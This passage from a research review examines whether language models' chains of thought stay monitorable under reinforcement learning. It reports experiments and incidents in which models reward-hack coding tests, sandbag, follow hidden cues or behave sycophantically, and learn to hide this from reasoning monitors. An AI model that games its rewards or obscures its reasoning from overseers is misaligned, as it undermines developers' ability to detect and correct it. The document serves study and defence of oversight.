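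If a monitor can recognise cheating so well, its verdict could be included in the reward. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model, on programming tasks deliberately made easy to cheat on. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more as training went on. Its reasoning openly described the cheating, and by halfway through training a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case.

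The team then changed the reward so that an attempt had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The new model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first one, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking, meaning that the model still cheats but its reasoning no longer shows it.

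Group-relative training shows why this can happen. Suppose a group contains one attempt of each kind:

| Attempt | Reward for passing | Advantage | Reward for passing with clean reasoning | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Cheats openly | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Cheats silently | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

The second reward penalizes open cheating but scores silent cheating the same as a genuine solution. Early in training, when nearly all cheating is open, the penalty mostly discourages cheating. Later, on tasks too hard for the model to solve, silent cheating may be the only way to get any reward. This would explain why the results depended so much on how long training continued.

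The timing is clearest when we compare using the monitor in the reward with using it as a filter. For the filtered model, Baker and colleagues left the reward unchanged, sampled up to 32 solutions to each task, and kept the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the model with the monitor in its reward did better than the filtered model, with more genuine solutions and no more cheating. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating rose quickly among the accepted solutions of the model with the monitor in its reward, while it stayed low for the filtered model. Halfway through training, the filtered model often produced no acceptable solution in 32 tries, though for many purposes that is better than a fake solution.

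A developer could in principle keep the early gains by stopping in time. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the number of flags falls whether the model is cheating less or only mentioning it less. Baker and colleagues could tell the difference only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating.

They count a monitor's score in the reward as process supervision, and they conclude that the traditional safety case for process supervision needs qualifying. In their experiment, the grader approved of the reasoning, much as OpenAI had hoped in 2023 that people would endorse the reasoning of models trained on step labels. But by the end, the grader's approval was no longer evidence of honest work. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a similar effect in three other training environments. Adding a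 monitor's score to the reward made obfuscation worse, though some obfuscation appeared without it.

### The Gemini training run

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides a second case, this time from a run that wasn't designed to study obfuscation. Cheng quotes a passage in which Google analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

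Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by a relative 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. At the start, 11.2% of the hacks were silent, meaning that the reasoning didn't mention them. By the end, 36.4% were. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of hacks, these percentages can be combined:

| | Start | End |
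|---|---|---|
| All hacks (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Silent | 11.2 | 45.9 |

On this estimate, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. A developer who relied on the frequency of hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

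These figures also imply that even a monitor that read every chain perfectly and never raised a false alarm could have caught at most 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. Its monitorability score would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.64, which is a serious loss but milder than the one Baker and colleagues observed.

Google compared this with a similar run with the reasoning hidden, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is the best reason to think that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the drop in mentions. However, this is only one pair of runs, and a production model trains on far more data and a wider range of tasks.

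### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Results like these have made some developers wary of grading the reasoning at all. OpenAI has committed to not directly optimising its frontier models' reasoning chains. Guan and colleagues describe this as putting no direct pressure on the chains' style or content during reinforcement learning, but they call the boundary porous. One of OpenAI's safety methods, deliberative alignment, includes a round of training on reasoning chosen for its content.

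Developers also have commercial reasons to grade the chain. Companies that show users the reasoning will want it to follow their content rules, and shorter chains are cheaper. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by a separate model, so that the original chain can stay free of such rules. Where no substitute exists, they think developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model.

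Following such a policy is harder than adopting it. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the judge models in its training had been able to read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. It had found the problem with a new system that scans training runs for it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by an AI safety research organisation that saw an early draft, sets out OpenAI's evidence that this did no clear damage:

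- Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores that the judges gave.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its score unaffected, but it did not retrain the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, for example to sound more confident. The amounts it tried did not substantially change the properties it measured, and all but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

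Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence because it rules out a large effect that was plausible beforehand. It can't rule out a small effect on something rare. The affected judge scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of those, and the judge marked it down each time, this would affect only 15 attempts in every million. Neither the judge's average scores nor the monitorability score would visibly change, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning such goals.

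Whether such a weak signal could teach a model anything depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood guesses it might have been ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the judge's scores, the changed scores would still cover up to 1.5 billion tokens, more than in almost any published research on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly answer this concern, but training might change a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals faster or slower than it changes a confident tone.

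Redwood says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. It puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar problems at perhaps 3%. It adds that the evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of publishing selectively.

Redwood expects that a monitor would probably still notice if such a model tried to do something harmful. But developers might lose earlier evidence that the model had bad goals. Baker and colleagues argue that an "evil" thought shouldn't matter unless it eventually affects an output, which is a sensible rule for a monitor meant to stop bad actions. It is less suitable for a developer deciding whether to release a model or train the next one on its outputs, because that developer would want to know about the thought before it affected an output.

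Anthropic's accidents affected a larger share of training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also trained on the reasoning of the earlier Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

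The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research points out that someone could have read 100 random inputs to the reward and looked for reasoning. If 8% of inputs contain it, the chance of missing it in all 100 is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same check would almost certainly have missed it. To catch errors this rare, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

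Redwood says the exposure significantly reduces its confidence that Mythos Preview's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models disclose less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. Anthropic's published case for the model's safety did not rely much on the reasoning. In the same article, Redwood congratulated OpenAI for apparently keeping its own chains free of such training. OpenAI's disclosure came later, so even well-informed outsiders can't assume that a policy against grading the reasoning was followed in training.

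### Models trained with and without rewards on their reasoning

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) approached the question by comparing existing models. DeepSeek rewarded R1 mainly for correct answers, whereas developers of older models without a separate reasoning stage usually used a reward model that scored everything the model wrote, including any working. If rewarding the reasoning makes it less faithful, the older models should disclose less.

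The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue made a model switch its answer, a judge model checked whether the reasoning gave the cue as a cause of the switch. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count. In another cue, a black square marked the correct option in a series of easy examples, then marked a possibly wrong option in the real question.

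| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini, reasoning | Qwen, reasoning | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| Black square | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| Long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, V3, mentioned the professor's influence only 7% of the time. The last row is the most discouraging for controlling stance, because users often put pressure on a model's position by expressing doubt, and hardly any chain mentioned that the doubt had influenced the answer. Chua and Evans suggest that models may treat some influences as more acceptable to mention than others. A professor's opinion, for example, may be more acceptable because it is a respectable reason to change one's mind.

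To test their explanation, the researchers took pairs of responses in which a reasoning model gave the same answer to the same question, but only one response mentioned the cue's influence. A reward for the final answer would be the same for both. GPT-4o, standing in for a reward model, then scored each response for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, it gave the higher score to the response that didn't mention the cue's influence in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on which model had written the pair. Always choosing the shorter response would have selected that response even more often, in 69% to 82% of cases.

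Ordinary preference training could plausibly discourage disclosure in this way without anyone intending it. A judge that isn't told the model switched its answer compares a response containing a confused passage about a professor with one containing a confident explanation. But the experiment didn't train any models, and the real reward models may have had different preferences from GPT-4o.

The comparison between models isn't controlled either. Reasoning models often write chains two to five times as long, which gives them more room to mention a cue. R1 wasn't trained purely on outcome-based reward, since DeepSeek's safety score covered its reasoning. A version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output admitted the professor's influence 48% of the time, compared with nearly 0% for the ordinary Llama assistant. Imitating long, exploratory reasoning can therefore produce much of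 the openness, whatever reward originally shaped that reasoning.

The percentages also depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, while an earlier study found 39%. The newer test used more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. These scores are useful for comparing models on the same test, but they don't show how honest R1 is in general.

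### Where rewarding steps could still help

The strongest case for process supervision is that readers can check a chain of correct, fully written steps even if the chain isn't faithful, just as they can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. If training on the steps reduces reasoning errors, as imitation did for Uesato and colleagues, an auditor has fewer false steps to sort out and can accept the conclusion because the argument holds. This may be the kind of transparency that matters most for mathematics, or for a literature review that lists the excluded trials and the reasons for excluding them.

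Rewarding correct steps may also give the model less incentive to hide its reasoning. If a grader marks "there are 2 days in a day" as wrong, the model can't easily avoid the penalty by deleting the line, because the grader can also mark down the resulting gap in the calculation. But if a monitor penalises the model for admitting that it plans to cheat, the model can delete the admission without leaving a gap. Baker and colleagues used this kind of monitor in their experiments, so their results are a weak guide to what happens when a reward covers only the correctness of each step.

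Penalising admissions in the reasoning chain may do limited damage to monitorability if the penalty is narrow. Guan and colleagues trained two models to be harder to monitor. They rewarded the first for reasoning that would make its later actions hard to predict, and its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because its chains became much shorter. They penalised the second only for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its monitorability fell slightly on impossible programming tasks and held up on the other 12 evaluations.

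That result is reassuring about accidental grading of reasoning, and it fits what OpenAI found after its own accident. But Guan and colleagues suspect that the effect was small because the three topics seldom came up in training. The effect could be larger if a developer graded political reasoning for balance, because almost every training prompt would elicit the thoughts being graded. The reward could also penalize a chain for revealing a preference, which would make it more like the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment than a step label in algebra.

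Developers may be able to limit the damage or repair some of it. Baker and colleagues suggest applying process supervision to only part of the chain, though they haven't tested this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can partly restore monitorability after pressure from a monitor has reduced it.

A developer can often improve a model's sourcing without the risk of training it to hide its reasoning. Suppose a model writing about rent control recalls that landlords withdrew one in ten flats, and writes in its reasoning that it should now look for a study that agrees. If a grader penalised this, the model might search more openly, or it might just stop writing down that it started from a remembered figure. Readers would then lose one of the few ways to find that out. A grader could instead check whether the search found studies with different figures and whether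 the text reports them. This would put no direct pressure on what the model writes in its reasoning.

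## Does the reasoning stay transparent if only the output is rewarded?

The reasoning stays only partly transparent if only the output is rewarded. Leaving the reasoning chain out of the reward removes one incentive for the model to hide things there, but doesn't encourage it to disclose anything. In the most direct test so far, a monitor that read the chains missed more than four in five cases of reward hacking, even though the reward had never covered the chains. The reasoning seems to stay informative mainly when a model needs it to work out how to earn the reward, and models seldom need it for that when the reward is for a style or a stance.

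### The case for leaving the chain alone

When only the output is rewarded, candid and evasive reasoning earn the same reward if they lead to the same output, so a model gains nothing directly from making its reasoning look good. The best evidence for rewarding only the output comes from Baker and colleagues, whose model cheated more and more when rewarded only for passing tests but kept describing the cheating in its chain of thought.

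OpenAI has a policy of not grading its models' chains of thought because they are useful in practice. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the company already reads them to catch reward hacking in its frontier models and internal agents. OpenAI kept the policy after it accidentally graded chains of thought.

The chain of thought only needs to include information the monitor doesn't already have, so the policy doesn't require a complete record of the model's computation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The chain is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that already has that fact can still follow the working.

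The same post removes one piece of evidence against the policy. During a long reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, monitorability had appeared to fall on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The test compares 30 runs of each problem with an intervention meant to induce sandbagging against 30 runs without it. If the intervention has no real effect, about half the problems will still show a small one by chance, which lowers the score because the monitor appears to miss sandbagging that never happened. The team now uses 60% of the runs to select problems with a clear effect and the other 40% to compute the score. From about step 600 of the training run, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, so the team no longer reports a score for that period. The apparent drop was noise, but without a score the test can't show whether the chains stayed informative.

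### Three rewards that contradict the prompt

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when a model is rewarded for something other than following the prompt. They built three tasks, each with a true reward that matches the prompt and a faulty one that doesn't. Both rewards depend only on the output.

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | True reward | Faulty reward |
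|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer in at most N words | 1 within the limit, 0 above it | 1 above the limit, 0 within it |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Highest for scores of 0.5 and 0.5 | Highest for 0.9 to the Gemini response and 0.1 to the Claude response |
| Coding | Write a solution that passes all tests | 1 if all ten tests pass, otherwise 0 | 1 if some tests pass and some fail, otherwise 0 |

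The first two tasks resemble controlling style and preference. For the length task, the researchers set N separately for each model, between 909 and 1,472 words, so that only about a tenth of its original answers would exceed it. For the judging task, they chose pairs of responses that people had rated equally good and labelled each response with the family of the model that wrote it. If the model being trained gives the Gemini response 0.8 and the Claude response 0.2, it earns 0.7 under the true reward and 0.9 under the faulty one. This counts as a hack because the scores are closer to the biased target than to an even split.

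Yan and Hewitt trained three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, once with each reward on each task. A monitor, GPT-5.6-luna, then read the instruction, the prompt and the reasoning chain, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task or something else. These are the averages over the three models:

| Task | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, faulty reward | Monitorability of hacks | Monitorability of the training reward |
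|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Judging | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Both monitorability scores multiply a true positive rate by a true negative rate, as in OpenAI's earlier work. The first measures whether the monitor flags the attempts that hack and not the others. The second measures whether it can tell which reward the model was trained on. Random guessing would score 0.25 on the second measure, and this monitor scored lower because it left most chains of thought unflagged. On average, it flagged only 18% of the hacking attempts.

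Replacing the older GPT-4.1-mini monitor with the better GPT-5.6-luna raised the two averages by only 0.09 and 0.12, with essentially no improvement on the judging task.

The faulty rewards are harsher than most real mistakes. Under the faulty coding reward, a correct program gets no reward, whereas ordinary incomplete tests would reward correct programs along with some wrong ones. The hacks would also be easier to catch in the output than in the chain of thought, since a few lines of code can count words. The experiment therefore tests what the chains reveal more than whether a developer would notice the hacking.

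### Why the reasoning follows the prompt

In the length task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the word limit, then wrote up to three times that many words. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to a model reasoning about what is in the prompt while its output adapts to what is rewarded. The prompt didn't include anything about a reward for long answers, so the model had little reason to discuss one.

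The way outcome-based reward assigns credit makes this worse. In the face-mask problem, the reward reinforced the nonsensical "2 days in a day" because the final answer was right. Here, if the model plans to stay under 909 words and then writes 2,000, the attempt earns full reward, and the update makes both the misleading plan and the long answer more probable. This can happen even if the reward doesn't favour misleading chains, as long as the original model usually begins by restating its instructions.

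The chains did change, however, in a way that made answers longer. Yan and Hewitt took chains from the hacking models and had the original, untrained models write answers from them. On the length task, 85% to 93% of these answers exceeded the limit. The chains mostly mentioned keeping the answer short, but they listed so many topics to cover that a long answer was almost inevitable. A chain can therefore cause the behaviour without helping a monitor predict it.

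On the judging task, the chains often ended with the scores, so the monitor could see that the model was about to give the Gemini response 0.9. A fair judge will sometimes strongly prefer one response, so a single score like this isn't suspicious. The bias shows only when someone compares many verdicts, just as covert political bias shows only across several texts.

In some coding runs, the chains of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check. In others, the gpt-oss models drafted the program in the chain, and the monitor could detect that the draft was wrong. This difference is why the coding scores varied so much between runs with the same settings.

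To check whether the models were only confused by instructions that contradicted the reward, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt and kept rewarding answers that exceeded it. This setup is closer to what a developer does when rewarding a style without mentioning it.

| Model | Monitorability of hacks, limit stated | Limit unstated | Monitorability of the reward, limit stated | Limit unstated |
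|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Nemotron | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Removing the contradiction helped the monitor only with gpt-oss-120b, whose chains listed more topics and so signaled that a long answer was coming. Reasoning length doesn't explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b wrote slightly longer chains but was much harder to monitor.

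These results seem to conflict with those of Baker and colleagues, whose model described its cheating openly when they rewarded only the output. The most likely explanation is that cheating on their programming tasks took some planning, which the model did in its chain of thought, while writing too much or giving Gemini a high score takes no planning. If so, a model rewarded only for its output stays more open about complicated hacks than about simple habits, which make up most of what people call style.

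### When the answer stops depending on the reasoning

Outcome-based reward can make reasoning less informative even when the reward is correct. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding right answers, and measured two properties of their reasoning chains before and after training.

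The causal importance of a chain is how much the model's answer depends on it. The researchers cut the chain off after each token $k$, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives the answer it gave after the full chain of $T$ tokens. The measure is the average difference between $p_k$ and $p_T$:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

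JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. If the model already assigned its answer a 95% probability before reasoning, and that probability stays the same throughout, the score is close to zero and the chain made no difference.

Sufficiency measures whether a chain determines the answer for another reader. A program first deletes the answer from the chain. A second model then answers twice, once from the chain alone and once from the chain and the question. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

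With the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one task, rotating and cropping matrices, the model's accuracy improved while its reasoning turned into a vague plan with no intermediate matrices.

To test whether the weak reasoning chains helped, Yu and colleagues trained copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies scored about 5 points higher on average than the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. Under outcome-based reward, the reasoning had stopped helping only on tasks the model could do without it.

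This is a problem for writing, where models may not need their reasoning much. In *R²-Write*, reasoning raised scores on two writing benchmarks by at most about 1%. If so, rewarding the finished text would do little to keep the reasoning connected to it. That is an extrapolation from puzzles with short answers, and neither measure would be easy to apply to a 300-word text.

### Spillover from the output to the reasoning

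A reward can also change the reasoning indirectly, by changing the output. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this feedback spillover and describes two ways it can happen.

Conditional spillover happens because the chain influences the output. Imagine 100 drafts about rent control that all favour landlords to the same degree. In 50 of them, the model admits the slant in its reasoning, and 40 of those 50 also admit it in the text. In the other 50, the reasoning is silent, and only 10 of the texts admit the slant. The developer gives a text 0 if it admits a slant and 1 if it doesn't:

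| Reasoning | Drafts | Text admits the slant | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the slant | 50 | 40 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Silent | 50 | 10 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in group-relative training. Although the grader never reads the reasoning, the update makes candid reasoning less likely, because candid reasoning tends to lead to candid texts. Every draft has the same slant, so the reward does not discourage it.

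Parametric spillover happens because the same weights produce the reasoning and the output. If training makes a model less likely to write certain words in its answers, it may also become less likely to write them in its reasoning. The *Roadmap* notes that penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output can suppress mentions of it in the reasoning while the cheating continues. It is unclear whether this indirect pressure could lead a model to encode its reasoning in a form people can't read.

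Spillover is a different problem from the one in Yan and Hewitt's experiment. Their rewards didn't penalise a model for admitting anything in its output. The models mostly didn't write down what the reward favoured, so spillover had little to remove. A developer who controls stance could easily have both problems, since a penalty for opinionated answers could spill over.

### Telling the model what the reward favours

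If models reason about what is in the prompt, a developer could put the reward in the prompt. The difficulty is that developers don't know about the flaws in their rewards, or they would have fixed them. Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, first infers the description from an ordinary training run:

1. During the run, the developer saves several outputs for each of 50 prompts every ten steps, along with their rewards.
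2. A language model sees the outputs for the five prompts with the most varied rewards and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours.
3. The developer puts each guess in the prompt of the untrained model and keeps the one that raises its reward most.
4. Training starts again from the original model. Half of the attempts at each prompt are written with the description in view, but the update treats all of them as responses to the ordinary prompt.

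The last step teaches the model to bring up the description without being shown it. In the other half of the attempts, the model doesn't see the description, which provides a contrast. In early experiments, the researchers showed the model the description in every attempt, and nearly every reasoning chain mentioned it. Mentioning it therefore didn't separate high-scoring attempts from low-scoring ones, so the reward could not favour it.

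The descriptions of the faulty rewards were often blunt. According to one, the reward favours the Gemini response whatever its quality. After the second run, the monitor flagged 85% of the hacking attempts, up from 18%. Yan and Hewitt report that monitorability rose by 24 points for hacks (from 0.13 to 0.37) and by 42 points for the training reward (from 0.17 to 0.59). The models still hacked in 79% of attempts, down from 87%, and most of the drop came from one model on the length task.

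The gains came with more false alarms. In the judging task, the true reward also favoured an odd result, an exact tie whatever the quality of the responses. Models that had learned to mention this looked suspicious to the monitor, although they were doing what the researchers wanted. Some apparent false alarms in coding were more defensible. For example, a model might plan to write a faulty program but fail every test, which didn't count as a hack because the faulty reward required at least one pass.

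A developer who has read that the reward favours Gemini should probably fix the reward instead of training a model to talk about it. The method makes more sense for finding flaws, or for dealing with flaws that would take too much work to remove.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. Information can travel from the prompt to the answer through the reasoning chain, or it can bypass the chain, because the model can look back at the prompt while it writes the answer. They weaken the direct route during the update in four ways:

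- The update mask prevents the answer's tokens from drawing on the prompt's tokens while the algorithm computes the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that computation intact but stops the update from strengthening the direct connections.
- The chain-only gradient lets only the positions in the reasoning chain contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- Adversarial training disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that an answer which relies on it directly becomes less dependable.

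The model still generates its attempts in the usual way. In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems that came with a guess from a "Stanford professor", which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the guess and seldom mentioned it. All four changes made it mention the guess much more often. The chain-only gradient also helped it solve more of the problems where the guess was wrong.

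In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded only for passing tests they could see. Under every method, they learned to pass nearly all of those tests, partly by writing tables of the expected answers, but they passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. With ordinary training, such a table almost never appeared in the reasoning before it appeared in the program. Three of the four changes, all but the gradient mask, made it appear in the reasoning much more often, which gave a monitor a better chance of seeing the cheating but did not stop it.

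The effect also carried over to a kind of influence absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics and added wrong hints only in the test. The model followed the hints about as often after ordinary training as after training with the chain-only gradient. As ordinary training went on, its reasoning mentioned the hints less and less. With the chain-only gradient, about 90% of the chains that followed a hint contained its value. The two masks were too demanding to run at this size because the resources they need grow with the square of the text's length.

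The approach pushes information from the prompt into the reasoning, so it may miss preferences about style and stance that the model learned in training. It might lead a judge to mention the label "Gemini", which is in the prompt, but there is less reason to expect it to reveal a learned preference for long answers or for the landlords' side.

### Training models to name their influences

A more direct remedy is to train the model to include in its reasoning what influenced its answer. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this before reinforcement learning. They give Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that points to a wrong answer, and select cases where the cue changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention the cue. They then use another model to edit the reasoning so that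 it states the cue's influence, and train Llama to imitate the edited version.

The team used two kinds of cue for this stage and then ran reinforcement learning with a flawed reward that paid for following seven kinds. On the five new ones, the results were:

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Admits the cue, before | Admits the cue, after | Undetected hacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|
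| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

By the end of training, all three models followed the cues almost every time. First training a model to ignore cues made its reasoning less transparent, because the reward later taught it to follow them again, and by then it had become less likely to mention them.

In the bottom row, reinforcement learning more than doubled how often the model admitted the cue, even though the reward never covered the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model which already tends to admit a cue learns the hack more easily by reasoning about it openly. Rewarding only the output can therefore make a model more open or more silent about the cue, depending partly on how it reasoned before training.

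The admissions became less useful as training continued. Models increasingly wrote only that they had a hint, without saying what they would have answered otherwise. Late in training, they admitted an influence almost every time, whether or not there was one. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on harder tasks, training a model to discuss reward hacks might lead it to find hacks it would otherwise have missed.

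Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that makes the model's behaviour predictable. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer if the prompt were different, for instance without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model gets up to ten tries at rewriting its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more probable and misleading reasoning less probable.

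In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning and answered no, but did not write that the opinion had decided its answer. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered no. The model was as sycophantic as before, but readers could now see this in its reasoning.

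On general-knowledge questions with cues, the method raised gpt-oss-120b's monitorability by 35 points on a 100-point scale. On a logical inference test, the monitor caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The gains were much smaller in other conditions. When the cue argued against an answer instead of for one, the score for a larger Qwen model rose only from 53 to 57. When the questions were changed in various ways instead of having cues added, the simulator's accuracy improved by about 2 points, and training on one kind of change did not help with the other.

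This reward also grades the reasoning, but it gives the model a better incentive than the monitor used by Baker and colleagues. Their model could avoid a penalty by deleting an admission from its reasoning. Under Hase and Potts's reward, deleting a true admission makes the simulator's prediction worse, and so does adding a false one. However, Hase and Potts did not combine their reward with a strong reward for the output, and nobody has shown that the incentive lasts through long training with both.

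On puzzles, Yu and colleagues added either the sufficiency or the causal importance of the reasoning chain to the reward for a correct answer. Both measures generally rose, whichever one they rewarded, and accuracy stayed about the same. To check that the model wasn't scoring well just by copying the question into its reasoning, they removed paraphrases of the question and still found an improvement.

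The remedies differ in how far they depart from outcome-based reward and in what a developer has to know first:

| Method | Is it process supervision of the reasoning? | What the developer needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward description training (Yan and Hewitt) | No score for the chain, but the added description shapes it | Outputs and rewards from a full training run |
| Information-flow training (Jia and colleagues) | No | No knowledge of the hack, but control over the training algorithm |
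| Rewards for sufficiency or importance (Yu and colleagues) | Yes | Answers short enough to compare |
| Training to admit cues (Turpin and colleagues) | Yes, through edited examples | Known examples of influences |
| Counterfactual simulation (Hase and Potts) | Yes | Pairs of prompts that expose an influence |

Three of the five methods are forms of process supervision, so a developer who adopts one can no longer follow the simple rule of never training on the reasoning. Only training a model to admit cues, and counterfactual simulation when it uses cues, require someone to guess the hidden influence beforehand.

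### Rewarding a style or stance without stating it

Suppose a developer trains a model on requests for neutral accounts of rent control, using a judge model that gives slightly higher scores to texts sympathetic to tenants. If the model behaves like those in Yan and Hewitt's judging task, it will reason about fairness and list the best arguments for both groups, but still learn to favour tenants in its texts. An auditor who reads the reasoning will see apparent evidence of neutrality. Nobody has run this experiment with political texts, but the judging task is the closest to it, and it produced the least informative reasoning of the three tasks.

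The same can happen with a preference the developer intends. A company might reward a warmer tone or longer answers without mentioning this in the instructions, because the reward seems to be enough. The length task with no stated limit suggests that the reasoning often won't reveal such a target, even when the target doesn't contradict the prompt. That may be harmless for tone, but for stance it means the company has given the model a lean that neither the instructions nor the reasoning disclose.

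The simplest precaution is to state every intended target in the prompt during training. *Writer-R1* already gives its model the rubric with each request to improve its writing. It is untested whether this also keeps the reasoning informative, since Yan and Hewitt trained their models to do without the description.

To look for unintended targets, a developer could borrow the first half of reward description training and ask a language model what the highly rewarded outputs have in common. The answers need checking, because some descriptions produced for the models trained on the true coding reward claimed that it favoured familiar-looking programs over other valid ones, when it only ran the tests. A slight political lean spread over hundreds of texts would also be much harder to spot than a preference for anything labelled "Gemini". Giving the model mirrored prompts and comparing its final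 answers is a more dependable test of stance, because it works whether or not the lean appears in the reasoning.
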